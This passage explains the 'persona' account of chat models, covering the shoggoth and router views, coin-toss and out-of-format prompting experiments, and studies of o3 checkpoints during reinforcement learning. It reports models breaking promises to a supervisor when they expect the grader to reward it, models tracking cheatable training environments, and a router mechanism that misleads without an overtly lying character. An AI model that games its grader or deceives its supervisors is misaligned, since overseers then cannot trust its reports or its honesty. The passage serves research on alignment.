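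| Router | The characters, and in a limited sense a simple mechanism that chooses among them | Not always |
| Unfaithful actor | A second, human-like character who plays the Assistant | No |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, which wears the Assistant as a mask | No |

The name "shoggoth" comes from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On that view, the network could drop the mask in an unfamiliar situation and pursue goals unlike any in human writing.

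The router is a less dramatic possibility, but it could cause trouble that is hard to detect. Suppose a network can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to make Alice lie, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads people although neither character is dishonest, so a detector trained on characters' lies could miss it.

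Some evidence comes from prompting a chat model outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the markers that normally surround a user's message, it continued the text as part of a data file from a programming notebook, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably pursue them outside the chat format too, so this is evidence against the shoggoth view, in which such a network lies behind the assistant character.

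Another experiment counts against the idea that a chat model is still a pure predictor. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and stopped just before the result. One task was a harmless probability problem, and the other was something Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disprefers. The model completed the message with the side of the coin that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model usually put the chances at about even. A coin toss doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences, so a pure predictor should do the same, especially in a message that the Assistant isn't writing.

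Post-trained models are no longer predictors in the strict sense, although they keep much of a predictor's machinery. Marks and colleagues cite one comparison in which fewer than 1% of a chat model's internal features were new. The coin result fits several of the views. The Assistant's preferences may influence everything the network writes, the network may have learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way, or it may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know which view is right. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity about self-knowledge. Some post-trained models can recognise text they wrote earlier, while base models cannot, and the paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant's style.

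### What heavy reinforcement learning may change

Reinforcement learning can create goals even in a system that has never simulated characters. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting points, without training on human text. Marks and colleagues expect chatbots to differ because a network that can already simulate capable people can earn rewards more easily by adapting one of those characters. They accept that this argument may weaken as developers spend more on post-training, but they saw no sign that their account had become less useful during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

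The best evidence of a change comes from Højmark and colleagues, who studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected the grader, the program that scores its answers, to reward. These usually coincide. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

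| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward. OpenAI did not release these versions, and the effect varied between tasks. Newer models also show signs of tracking the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated training environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

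The results don't settle whether a character is responsible. Human writing is full of students who study for the test and employees who work to please the boss, and training could have moved the Assistant towards that type. The persona account can explain the finding this way, but an account that can explain so much is hard to test. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* explains similar behaviour without mentioning character. It argues that many training environments reward apparent success, and that models may continue to pursue it in ordinary use.

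The character of deployed models may be getting less distinct. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) reports the impression that recent models vary more in style and personality than older ones, which seemed to converse by rote. Greater variety could mean that the persona is weaker, or that it is richer and no longer relies on templates.

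*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for today's models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. No training document records how a superintelligent Claude behaves, so a network trained to that level would have to extrapolate, and the result need not match what people would want on reflection. Models already combine the Assistant's manner with skills that no person in the training data had, such as writing commands in Anthropic's own format for using tools. This is weak evidence that the character would hold up in a superintelligent model, because learning a new format is a much smaller step than coming to understand the world far better than any of the people the character was based on.
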